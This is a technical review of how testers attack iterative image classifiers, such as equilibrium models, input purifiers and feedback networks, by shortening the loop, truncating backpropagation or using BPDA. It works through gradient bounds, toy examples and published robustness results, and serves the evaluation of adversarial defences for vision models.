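# Attacking iterative image classifiers through fewer iterations or intermediate states

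## Iterative classifiers and the ways to attack only part of the loop

An iterative image classifier reaches its label by applying one computation repeatedly to its own output, whereas an ordinary network passes the image once through a fixed stack of layers. Some iterative classifiers have feedback connections, some search for an internal state that stops changing, and some clean the image in small steps before an ordinary classifier labels it. Researchers have proposed many of them as defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Testers usually evaluate such a defence by attacking it, but attacking every iteration takes a lot of computation, so they often attack only part of the loop. They run fewer iterations than the defence does, or aim at a state inside the loop, and then try the altered image on the full defence. This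 sometimes gives a strong attack, but in other cases the attack is weak and makes the defence look safer than it is.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels incorrectly. In most of this literature, distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, written $\ell_\infty$, and the limit on that change is $\epsilon$.

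CIFAR-10, a common test set, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8, about 3% of the range. People rarely notice a change of that size. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, testers usually choose a limit of 4/255.

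Within the limit, the attacker wants the change that most increases the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

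The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every value in the image, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. An attacker repeats this for ten to several hundred steps. These steps are separate from the defence's iterations. One PGD step against a 50-iteration defence may involve all 50 iterations, one, or none.

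Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack, so it depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. If an attack fools a classifier on 40 images out of 100, the robust accuracy is 60%, but a better attack might fool it on 90. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, therefore treat any measured figure as an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that when an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases.

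### Two kinds of loop

Most iterative classifiers fit the formula

$$z_{k+1} = f(z_k; x), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1,$$

where $x$ is the image, $z_k$ is the state after $k$ iterations and $f$ is the computation that repeats. A readout $g$ turns the last state into class scores, $g(z_N)$. The number $N$ is the inference depth. Some defences answer from an earlier state, or from an average over several; whichever they use is the readout state.

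In one kind of loop, used by deep equilibrium models, the image enters $f$ again at every iteration. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) describes these models as a single layer that repeatedly receives its own previous output together with the image, until the output settles at a fixed point $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. In practice, a numerical solver runs for $N$ iterations to search for the fixed point. The state is a set of internal features and can start at zero, so all its information about the image comes from feeding the image in at each iteration.

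In the other kind, the image is only the starting point. This is the usual design of input purification, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Adaptive Denoising Purification, one of the defences that Croce and colleagues examined, adds random noise to the image, then makes ten small corrections, each in a direction supplied by a network trained on noisy pictures. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The defence repeats this whole process ten times with fresh noise and averages the class probabilities. The corrections never use the input image again after the noise is added, so the formula simplifies to $z_{k+1} = f(z_k)$ with $z_0 = x + \text{noise}$. Diffusion purification has the same form. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) describes it as adding a limited amount of Gaussian noise and then removing it one step at a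 time with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to denoise.

Defences in the same family can have different kinds of loop. A feedback network may receive the image on every pass, but CNN-F, the feedback network that Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, encodes the image into features once and then revises those features, so its loop belongs with the purifiers. One purifier in the study by Croce and colleagues is a mixed case, because it keeps its output within 8/255 of the image it received, which gives the image some influence on every step.

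If a classifier takes the image as input at every iteration, an attacker's change to the image can affect the answer through the last iteration alone, through the last two, and so on. The change can only act through all $N$ iterations if the image is used just to set the initial state.

### Unrolling, and why attackers avoid it

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, needs a finite chain of operations. An attacker can provide one by unrolling the loop, which means writing it out as $N$ successive layers that share the same weights. Differentiating the final loss through all of them gives the full-loop gradient. Most of these evaluations assume a white-box setting, which allows this because the attacker has the code and the weights and lacks only the random draws the defence will make. Attackers who stop short of the full unroll do so because it takes too much compute or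 memory, or because the resulting gradient is of little use.

Memory is the most familiar obstacle. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every iteration until the backward pass needs them, so storage grows in proportion to $N$. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB diffusion model takes up to 25 GB. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps on a purifier that takes 1,500. Time is also an obstacle. Their attack on that purifier uses 100 PGD steps and averages over 20 random runs at each, so it needs three million purification steps per image, not counting the backward passes.

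Even with unlimited memory, the gradient may be poor. Athalye and colleagues observe that an unrolled loop amounts to an extremely deep network, in which gradients can vanish or explode. This happens because the chain rule multiplies one factor per iteration. If every factor were 0.9, the gradient would shrink to about half a percent of its size over 50 iterations; if every factor were 1.1, it would grow more than a hundredfold. In real loops the factors are matrices, which can shrink the gradient in some directions and stretch it in others. For loops that carry out an optimisation, Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variable that restricts the search to images the loop leaves unchanged, so the attack never needs the loop's gradient.

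Some loops contain steps with no useful derivative. CNN-F has operators that switch behaviour with the sign of the feedback signal, so Huang and colleagues had to approximate the operators' gradients for end-to-end attacks. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier that is hard to differentiate because it projects values, clips them and solves an optimisation problem inside the loop.

Randomness is a separate difficulty. If a purifier draws new noise on every run, the gradient may point in quite different directions from one run to the next, and a perturbation that works for one draw may fail on another. The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from many runs of the defence on the same image. EOT multiplies the computation by the number of runs, and it does not solve the problems of memory use, vanishing gradients or steps that have no derivative.

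All of these except memory use can produce gradient masking, where adversarial images exist within the limit but the gradients contain too little information for the attacker to find them. Athalye and colleagues sort the causes that come from a defence's design into missing or incorrect gradients, random gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A purifier with many noisy, clipped iterations can have all three at once. High memory use is an indirect problem because it leads the tester to use an approximation that may itself be weak.

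### Four constructions

The attack depth $K$ is the number of iterations the attacker runs or differentiates through. Papers tend to use "fewer steps" for several different procedures, which the table lists separately, along with the full-loop gradient for comparison.

| Construction | Iterations run forward | Where the attacker places the loss | What the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
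| Shortened loop | $K$ | Readout of $z_K$ | All $K$ iterations |
| Truncated backward pass | $N$ | Readout of $z_N$ | The last $K$ iterations |
| Loss on intermediate states | Up to $N$ | One or more states before the last | Iterations leading to those states, or an estimate |
| BPDA with the identity | $N$ | Readout of $z_N$ | The readout only |
| Full-loop gradient | $N$ | The defence's own readout state | Every iteration |

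A shortened loop can serve as a surrogate, a model that takes less computation to attack than the real defence. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and then tries it on the real defence, a step called transfer. Mądry and colleagues discuss transfer as a method for attackers who have no direct access to the target, but an attacker who shortens a loop usually has full access and uses the surrogate by choice. With $K = 0$, the purifier is skipped and the attack targets the underlying static model, the plain classifier behind the defence. An equilibrium model that starts from zero has no equivalent case, because its state contains no information about the image until the first iteration. In diffusion purification, a shorter loop commonly covers the same range of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the surrogate's states need not match any state of the real loop.

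With a truncated backward pass, the attacker runs the defence at full depth and computes the loss from its actual output, but backpropagates through only the last $K$ iterations. This suits equilibrium models, where the image enters each of those iterations. A closely related method, which Yang and colleagues call the unrolling-based phantom gradient, applies a few more iterations to the state the solver returned and differentiates through those. Truncation is harder to use on a purifier, because the gradient stops at $z_{N-K}$ and the image affects that state only through the earlier iterations, which the backward pass omits. The attacker then has to approximate the missing gradient, for instance by treating the omitted iterations as if they changed nothing.

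To place a loss on an intermediate state, the attacker computes the output the defence would give if it stopped there and pushes that output towards an error. If the attack uses a single state $z_K$ and takes the gradient through all $K$ iterations that led to it, this is the same calculation as attacking a shortened loop, provided that the shortened copy takes the same steps. CNN-F's "first" attack, which targets the output before any feedback has acted, fits either description. The two methods differ when the attacker combines states. Yang and colleagues estimate a gradient at each state of an equilibrium model and average these gradients, so that the perturbation works against the whole sequence of states.

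Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defence forward and substitutes an easier function when computing gradients. The substitute can be a network trained to imitate the defence. More often it is the identity, on the reasoning that a purifier returns roughly the picture it received:

$$\nabla_x\, g(z_N(x)) \approx \nabla_z\, g(z)\big|_{z = z_N(x)}.$$

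Using the identity in the backward pass makes sense only if the loop outputs an image, which rules out equilibrium models. This form of BPDA is easy to confuse with attacking a loop shortened to $K = 0$, since both use the gradient of the plain classifier. But the $K = 0$ attack evaluates that gradient at the perturbed image, while BPDA evaluates it at the image after purification, so only BPDA responds to what the defence does with each new perturbation. Athalye and colleagues thought this important because they found that, on some defences, using a substitute in both passes worked far less well than using one in the backward pass alone.

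Published attacks often combine these techniques. Against one 20-step purifier, Croce and colleagues shortened the loop to five steps, used BPDA for the gradient through them, and averaged over random starts with EOT, so the attack's success or failure can't be attributed to the shortened loop alone.

### Three views of how to attack

Researchers disagree about which part of the loop an attacker should use. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) study defences that compress an image repeatedly. In *Keep It Real*, they argue for attacking a shorter loop and transferring the result to the full one, because gradients through a few iterations stay informative when gradients through many do not. Yang and colleagues argue for attacking the intermediate states, because the usual gradients for equilibrium models skip the steps the solver took to reach its answer. Du and colleagues argue for differentiating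 through the whole loop, because any approximation may weaken the attack. They avoid the memory obstacle by recomputing states during the backward pass, which about doubles the running time.

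## How cutting the loop short changes the attack gradient

The three views of how to attack a loop differ on how good the gradient reaching the image is after the attacker cuts out some iterations. The chain rule gives an exact expression for this gradient, and in small loops we can work out by hand when it has the right sign.

### The gradient as a sum over iterations

In the loop $z_{k+1} = f(z_k; x)$, a small change to the image $x$ affects $z_{k+1}$ in two ways: it alters the computation at iteration $k$ directly, and it has already altered the state $z_k$ on which that computation acts. Let $D_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the image at iteration $k$, called the direct effect below, and let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives with respect to the state, called the state Jacobian. Then

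$$\frac{dz_{k+1}}{dx} = J_k \frac{dz_k}{dx} + D_k.$$

Substituting this equation into itself, from the last iteration back to the start, gives

$$\frac{dz_N}{dx} = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_{N-1} J_{N-2} \cdots J_{k+1} D_k \;+\; J_{N-1} \cdots J_0 \frac{dz_0}{dx}.$$

Each term of the sum describes how the image, entering at iteration $k$, affects $z_N$ through the later state Jacobians. The final iteration has no later Jacobians, so its term is just $D_{N-1}$. The term outside the sum is the image's influence through the starting state. Multiplying the whole expression by the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_N$ gives the full-loop gradient.

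A truncated backward pass of depth $K$ keeps the direct-effect terms of the last $K$ iterations and drops the earlier ones, along with the starting-state term. The remaining terms are exact because the attacker has run the real loop and takes the Jacobians at the states it visited. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the same method to train language models that apply one block of layers repeatedly. They point out that it gives the exact gradient of the loss through the last few iterations if one treats the earlier state as a constant.

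A shortened loop produces a different sum. It has $K$ direct-effect terms and a starting-state term, but the Jacobians come from the first $K$ iterations, and only $K$ of them, instead of $N$, multiply the starting-state term. The loss derivative also comes from the readout of $z_K$, while the deployed classifier predicts from $z_N$. Unlike a truncated backward pass, which computes part of the deployed classifier's gradient, a shortened loop therefore computes the full gradient of a different function.

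Shortening the loop reduces the compute needed for each gradient. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) puts the compute for differentiating backwards through a function at three to four times that for evaluating it. At the lower figure, and including the forward pass, one gradient for a 50-iteration defence takes as much compute as 200 forward iterations with the full loop, 65 with a backward pass truncated to depth 5, and 20 with the loop shortened to 5 iterations.

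### How much a truncated backward pass drops

Suppose that every state Jacobian has norm at most $r$, so that one iteration multiplies a small difference between two states by $r$ at most, and that every direct effect has norm at most $B$. The direct-effect term from $j$ iterations before the last is then at most $B r^j$. Truncation drops the terms from $j = K$ to $j = N-1$, whose total is at most

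$$\sum_{j=K}^{N-1} B r^j = B\,\frac{r^K - r^N}{1-r} \;\le\; \frac{B r^K}{1-r} \qquad (r < 1).$$

The starting-state term, which truncation also drops, is at most $r^N \lVert dz_0/dx \rVert$. The error in the loss gradient is at most the sum of these two quantities times the norm of the loss derivative at $z_N$.

A loop with $r$ below 1 is a contraction. Every iteration brings any two states closer together, so the effect of the early states fades, at a rate that depends heavily on $r$. To bring the bound on the dropped input terms down to 1% of $B/(1-r)$, the most that all the input terms could add up to, an attacker needs 7 iterations if $r$ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. The bound therefore justifies using only a few iterations for some loops but not for others.

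At $r = 1$, the terms of the geometric series no longer shrink. Each dropped term may be as large as $B$, and together they may reach $(N-K)B$, which grows with the depth of the defence. When $r > 1$, the earliest terms can be the largest, and truncation then discards most of the gradient. The truncated gradient may still be good if the dropped terms cancel one another, but the bound is no reason to expect this.

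The norm condition is somewhat stricter than necessary. Near a fixed point, Huang, Shi and colleagues require only that the spectral radius of the state Jacobian $J$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. The error after $K$ steps is then $J^K$ times the derivative of the fixed point, and it decays geometrically. But a matrix with a small spectral radius can still amplify some directions in its first several powers, so the condition does not guarantee a small error at $K = 1$ or 2.

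Both conditions can fail in trained networks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that solves puzzles iteratively, was trained with gradients through only the last two of its six steps, on the assumption that its state had reached a fixed point by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, found that the state was still changing noticeably. In a simplified version of the network, differentiating through a full cycle of seven steps instead of using the short gradient raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. This result concerns training, and there is no reason to expect a gap of the same size in attacks. But an attacker could easily make the same faulty assumption, particularly since Yang and colleagues observed that adversarially trained equilibrium models take more iterations to settle and sometimes lose their fixed point.

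### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Let the state and the image each be a single number, with

$$z_{k+1} = 0.9\,z_k + x, \qquad z_0 = -4x, \qquad N = 20.$$

Every state Jacobian is 0.9 and every direct effect is 1. Solving the recurrence gives $z_k = (10 - 14 \times 0.9^k)\,x$, so the full gradient of $z_{20}$ with respect to $x$ is about 8.3. If the loss rises with $z_{20}$, the attacker should raise $x$. The table gives the gradients from the two methods that need less computation.

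| Attack depth $K$ | Shortened loop | Truncated backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.34 | 1.90 |
| 3 | −0.21 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 5.12 | 6.51 |
| 20 (full loop) | 8.30 | 8.30 |

With one, two or three iterations, the gradient through the shortened loop has the wrong sign. An attacker using $K = 1$ would lower $x$. Lowering it by 0.1 raises $z_1$ by 0.26, so the attack works on the surrogate. But it also lowers $z_{20}$ by 0.83, which makes the perturbed input easier for the defence to classify than the original. A tester who looked only at the final accuracy would conclude that the defence is robust.

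Cutting the loop short can give the gradient the wrong sign because the starting state depends on $x$ with the opposite sign to the direct effects of $x$. The starting state's influence shrinks from −3.6 after one iteration to −0.49 after twenty, while the direct effects accumulate and take four iterations to outweigh it. A truncated backward pass leaves out the starting state, so its gradient has the right sign from $K = 1$, although at that point it is eight times too small.

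The truncation bound is much more pessimistic than the outcome here. To be certain of the sign from the bound alone, the attacker needs the kept part of the gradient to exceed the bound on the dropped part, which first happens at $K = 8$. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) uses a similar comparison to turn a bound on absolute error into one on relative error. The comparison is useful because the attacker can measure the kept part, but $r$ and $B$ are harder to estimate for a real network.

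If the starting state were zero, the two methods would agree at every $K$ in this example, and both would give gradients with the right sign. Both results depend on the loop being linear and the loss having a fixed slope. In a nonlinear loop, the Jacobians and direct effects change from one state to the next, and those of the early iterations may differ greatly from those near the answer.

Mehmood and colleagues study a version of this problem called the curse of unrolling, in which the states of a converging loop approach the fixed point steadily while their derivatives first move away from the fixed point's derivative. They show this with gradient descent on a regularised least-squares problem. Their bound on the derivative's error after $k$ iterations contains a term proportional to $k r^{k-1}$, which for $r = 0.9$ grows until about the tenth iteration and then falls. The error itself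 need not grow with the bound, but an attacker still shouldn't choose $K$ by checking that the shortened loop's output is close to the full loop's, because the gradient may converge much later.

To shrink the troublesome term, Mehmood and colleagues run the first $T'$ iterations without differentiating them, which reduces it by a factor of $r^{T'}$. The theorem is a good argument for preferring this truncated backward pass to a shortened loop when the defence feeds the image in at every iteration and converges. It is not an argument against the full-loop gradient, because it measures error against the derivative of the fixed point, while an attacker wants the derivative of the state the defence classifies from. If the defence stops at $z_N$ before converging, the full-loop gradient is the correct one, even if it is far from the derivative of the fixed point.

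### Theorems on truncated, one-step and phantom gradients

Most of the theory comes from work on training, which takes derivatives with respect to a network's weights or settings. The algebra is the same for derivatives with respect to the image, but the assumptions do not always hold.

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, study problems in which an outer loss depends on the result of an inner optimisation, for example choosing a training run's settings by how well the trained model performs. The inner loop is gradient descent with step size $\gamma$. Suppose the inner function curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ and at most $\beta$ in every direction, and $\gamma \le 1/\beta$. Then the error of a $K$-step truncated gradient is at most

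$$\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)^K}{\gamma\alpha}\,\lVert \nabla f \rVert\, M,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the final state and $M$ is the largest direct effect among the dropped terms, the starting state's included. This is the earlier bound with $r = 1 - \gamma\alpha$. If the function is known to curve upwards only around the last iterates, the fraction gives way to $2^{N-K+1}(1-\gamma\alpha)^K$, because each dropped iteration outside the well-behaved region might double the error. For $N = 20$ and $K = 10$ the extra factor is 2,048. The assumption mattered in practice as well: in an image-recognition experiment, the relative error fell exponentially with $K$ when a penalty term regularised the inner problem, and did not when Shaban and colleagues removed the penalty.

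They also prove that even a one-step gradient can have a positive inner product with the full gradient, so a short step along it moves the optimiser in the right direction. This holds for a large enough $N$ and a small enough $\gamma$ if the inner function is strongly convex everywhere and twice continuously differentiable, the outer loss depends on the settings only through the inner solution, and every direct-effect matrix has full rank in the sense that changing the settings can move the state in any direction.

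Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2023), in *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms*, drop the requirement that the loop be an optimisation. They assume a smooth contraction, a direct effect of norm at most $B$, and a direct effect that changes with the state at a rate of at most $L$. The one-step derivative then satisfies

$$\left\lVert D_{N-1} - \frac{dz^*}{dx} \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{rB}{1-r} + L\,\lVert z_{N-1} - z^* \rVert.$$

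Running the loop longer shrinks only the term containing $L$. The other term, $rB/(1-r)$, remains, so a well-converged forward pass does not make a one-step gradient accurate unless $r$ is small. The scalar loop above attains the bound, since the fixed point's derivative is 10, the one-step derivative is 1, and their difference of 9 equals $rB/(1-r)$. Differentiating the last $K$ iterations replaces the contraction factor $r$ with $r^K$. For algorithms such as Newton's method, whose state Jacobian is zero at the solution, the one-step derivative becomes exact as the loop converges.

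Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, ask for less than accuracy. Their phantom gradient replaces the fixed point's derivative with some cheaper matrix $A$, and their main theorem gives a condition under which the result still has a positive inner product with the exact gradient. In the notation used here, it is

$$\lVert (I-J)A - D \rVert < \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

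where $J$ and $D$ belong to the fixed point and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $D$, that is, the least and most that it stretches any direction of the state when the backward pass carries a gradient through it. The setting is again a contraction. If $A$ comes from $K$ undamped steps at the fixed point, the condition holds whenever $r^K < (\sigma_{\min}/\sigma_{\max})^2$. With equal singular values, as in the scalar loop, one step is enough for any $r$ below 1. With a ratio of ten between them and $r = 0.9$, this guarantee needs 44 steps. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *JFB*, reach nearly the same condition for the one-step case.

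All three direction results need the rank assumption, which is doubtful for an attack on an image. Wu Fung and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a network usually has far more weights than its state has components. But an attacker changes the image, which has only 3,072 values on CIFAR-10. If the state has more components than that, changes to the image cannot move the state in every direction, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and nothing can satisfy the condition.

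Truncation can give a gradient with the wrong sign even when the state has only two numbers. Let $a_{k+1} = 3x$ and $b_{k+1} = x - 0.5\,a_k$, and let the loss rise with $b$. This loop is a contraction with $r = 0.5$. Raising $x$ also raises $a$, so after two or more iterations the true gradient of $b$ with respect to $x$ is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Truncating to $K = 1$ holds $a$ constant and gives +1, which has the wrong sign. Truncating to $K = 2$ includes the effect of $x$ on $a$ and gives the correct sign.

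Breaking the assumptions did little harm in the training experiments. Shaban and colleagues tuned 5,000 settings that acted on 7,850 weights, so the full-rank assumption could not hold. Optimisation with short gradients stalled at points where the full gradient was not zero, yet test accuracy was 87.5% with one differentiated step and 88.3% with all 100. In another experiment, the one-step gradient sometimes had a negative inner product with the full one, but the final accuracies were still within half a percentage point. Wu Fung and colleagues also found their conditioning assumption unnecessary in practice, and suggest that averaging over many training samples hides the bad cases. An attack on one image does not average over samples. Training also aims for generalisation, and *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that an intermediate number of differentiated steps generalises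 best. An attacker only has to raise the loss on the image being attacked.

### Loops that take the image only as a starting point

In a purification loop of the form $z_{k+1} = f(z_k)$, every direct effect is zero. The whole sum disappears, and only the starting-state term remains:

$$\frac{dz_N}{dx} = J_{N-1} J_{N-2} \cdots J_0 \frac{dz_0}{dx}.$$

A truncated backward pass drops this term, so for any $K$ below $N$, the gradient that reaches the image is exactly zero. PGD takes the sign of zero as zero and never moves the image. The measured robust accuracy is therefore the accuracy on unattacked images, or on randomly perturbed ones if the attack starts from a random point.

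Contraction made truncation safe in the other kind of loop, where the bound $r^N$ limited only a small leftover term. Here, contraction hinders the attacker because the same bound limits the entire gradient. If a purifier clips its output to stay near the input, however, the input directly affects the pixels that reach the clipping limit, so the truncated gradient is nonzero only for those pixels.

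BPDA can restore the missing path by treating the first $N-K$ iterations as the identity. An attack could instead differentiate the first iterations and pass the gradient unchanged through the rest, as *FSNet* (2025) does for the correction loop in a neural network for constrained optimisation. The paper's bound on the resulting bias includes a term that shrinks geometrically with the number of differentiated iterations. Passing the gradient unchanged through the late iterations is reasonable for a loop that converges quickly, because those iterations hardly alter their input. For a purifier, it depends on how much cleaning the late iterations do.

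A shortened loop needs no such repair because it starts from the image and differentiates all $K$ iterations, so the path to $x$ is intact. This is an advantage over truncation for purifiers, but the gradient may still be wrong for the full defence.

### From a usable gradient to a successful attack

PGD with sign steps discards the size of the gradient, so gradients of 1.0 and 8.3 in the scalar loop produce the same step. The step also stays the same if the gradient is wrong by a different positive factor at every pixel. This is one reason crude gradients, including those from a one-step truncation, can give strong attacks.

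An error of sign moves a pixel by the full step in the wrong direction. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g$ the attacker's estimate, a small step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss by about

$$\alpha \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i),$$

so wrong signs are affordable on pixels where the true gradient is small and expensive where it is large. A positive inner product, which is what the direction theorems guarantee, does not settle the matter. Take $g = (1, 2)$ and $\hat g = (5, -1)$. Their inner product is +3, but the sign step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, for a change of $1 - 2 = -1$ times $\alpha$. The loss falls.

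These theorems only compare derivatives at a single input, so none of them guarantees a successful attack, even when all its assumptions hold. An attack has to take many steps, stay within the limit $\epsilon$ and push the final answer across a decision boundary, and the loss may curve along the way. With a surrogate, the attack can also move the defence's loss in the right direction and still achieve almost nothing, because the iterations that the attacker left out remove the perturbation.

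In a simple example, a purifier acts on two pixels, $p$ and $q$, measured as deviations from the clean image. Each of its ten iterations halves the sum $p+q$ and leaves the difference $p-q$ unchanged. The classifier's loss is $4(p+q)+(p-q)$, evaluated on the purified pixels. The attacker may change each input pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and shortens the loop to $K$ iterations.

| Attack depth $K$ | Gradient for $(p, q)$ | Sign step | Rise in loss on the full defence |
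|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 3) | both up | 0.008 $\epsilon$ |
| 1 | (3, 1) | both up | 0.008 $\epsilon$ |
| 2 | (2, 0) | $p$ up | 1.004 $\epsilon$ |
| 3 | (1.5, −0.5) | $p$ up, $q$ down | 2 $\epsilon$ |
| 10 (full loop) | (1.004, −0.996) | $p$ up, $q$ down | 2 $\epsilon$ |

At $K = 1$ the attack raises the surrogate's loss by $4\epsilon$, twice what any attack can achieve on the full defence. Almost all of this increase comes from the sum of the pixels, which the other nine iterations shrink to nearly nothing. BPDA with the identity does no better, since it uses the plain classifier's gradient of (5, 3). Three iterations are enough to match the full loop, because by then the purifier has reduced the weight on the sum from 4 to 0.5, below the weight of 1 on the difference. If the classifier put a weight of 100 on the sum, the attacker would need seven iterations.

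## The case for attacking a shorter loop and transferring the result

In the two-pixel purifier above, an attack through three iterations worked as well against the ten-iteration defence as an attack through all ten. Räber and colleagues argue that attackers should shorten the loop even when they have enough memory to differentiate all of it. A shortened loop has the same weights as the defence, so an image that fools one will often fool the other. Its gradient is less affected by the problems of unrolling and takes less computation, so the attacker can use more PGD steps, restarts or EOT samples.

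The attacker risks little by attacking a shorter loop, because an image that the full defence mislabels is a successful attack however the attacker found it. The method is in doubt only when the transferred attack fails.

### How alike the short and the full loop are

In some feedback networks the iterations change very little. *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) added three feedback loops to VGG16, a standard image network, and trained the result with four rounds of feedback. On ImageNet photographs with heavy random noise, plain VGG16 labelled 13.0% correctly. The feedback network labelled 18.0% correctly on its first pass, before any feedback, and 18.2% after four rounds. On images altered by a single gradient step, the three figures were 42.5%, 47.2% and 47.9%. Training with feedback had improved the weights,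 and running the feedback afterwards added little. An attack on the first pass of such a network therefore targets nearly the same classifier as an attack on all four rounds. However, similar accuracy does not prove that the two fail on the same images, and the paper did not test whether attacks transfer between different numbers of rounds.

The first iteration can matter a great deal, as it does in a recent defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that uses the text descriptions of the classes to adjust the image features, and then uses the image features to adjust the descriptions. On a set of texture photographs, accuracy was 38.5% with no update, 54.5% after one and 54.5% after two. A surrogate with $K = 1$ would therefore be almost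 identical to a deeper loop, but one with $K = 0$ would be a different classifier. The image features alone are a poor guide for choosing $K$, because they are within about two millionths of their fixed point even before the first update. The accuracy presumably rises because the update changes the class descriptions.

### Two attacks on CNN-F

The most detailed comparison of a short and a full attack on a feedback network comes from CNN-F. Its first pass is an ordinary one: several convolutional layers encode the image into features $h_0$, and the remaining layers turn those into class scores. A generative model then runs downwards from the scores and produces the features $g$ that would fit them. The network moves its own features part of the way towards these and classifies again:

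$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t).$$

Huang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1 in their adversarially trained models, which run for one or two iterations. After two iterations, the original encoding still has a weight of 81% in the features, so the first and last passes have much in common. The passes differ more in their operators, because only the later passes use switching operators that have no exact gradient.

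The "first" attack needs only the first iteration. The end-to-end attack computes the loss from the last iteration's scores and takes the gradient through the unrolled loop. In both cases, the complete network then classifies the perturbed image using either the last iteration's scores or the average over all iterations.

Huang and colleagues ran both attacks with PGD and with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which uses no gradients from the network. SPSA estimates which direction increases the loss by comparing the loss on randomly altered copies of the image. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of the pixel range on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

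| Data set and readout | PGD, first | PGD, end to end | SPSA, first | SPSA, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last iteration | 48.90 | 49.35 | 68.75 | 51.46 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 48.72 | 55.02 | 71.56 | 58.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST, last iteration | 79.19 | 78.34 | 87.10 | 87.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, average | 79.55 | 79.89 | 88.27 | 88.23 |

With PGD, the evidence for the shorter attack is mixed. For the last-iteration readout on CIFAR-10, the first-pass and end-to-end attacks differ by less than half a point, and the end-to-end figure has a standard deviation of 2.55 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the end-to-end attack is slightly stronger for the same readout. The first-pass attack is clearly stronger only for the averaged readout on CIFAR-10, by 6.3 points.

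Part of that advantage may come from what the attack targets. Huang and colleagues define the end-to-end attack as an attack on the last output and don't give a separate version for the averaged readout. The average must include the first pass, because the Fashion-MNIST model runs only one iteration and still gives different results for the two readouts. If the attack targeted only the last output, it left out some of the scores used to choose the label.

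The first-pass attack has its smallest advantage in the setting Huang and colleagues use for their main results. They also trained four CIFAR-10 variants, changing how many layers encode the image or how much weight clean images get in training. On these, first-pass PGD gave robust accuracies 8 to 24 points lower than end-to-end PGD.

They attribute the weakness of the end-to-end attack to the approximate gradients of the switching operators and the depth of the unrolled network. The approximation probably matters more at these depths, because two iterations make the unrolled network about three times as deep as the original, and backpropagation often works well in networks with more than a hundred layers.

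### Target quality and gradient quality

SPSA doesn't backpropagate, so neither of those two problems affects it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy to 51.46% when it attacked the full loop, compared with 68.75% when it attacked the first pass. Attacking the full loop worked better in all five CIFAR-10 settings with the last-iteration readout, by 4 to 17 points. The full loop is therefore the better target when the attacker doesn't depend on its gradient. On Fashion-MNIST, SPSA barely lowered accuracy from its clean level of about 90%, so those results can't show which target is better.

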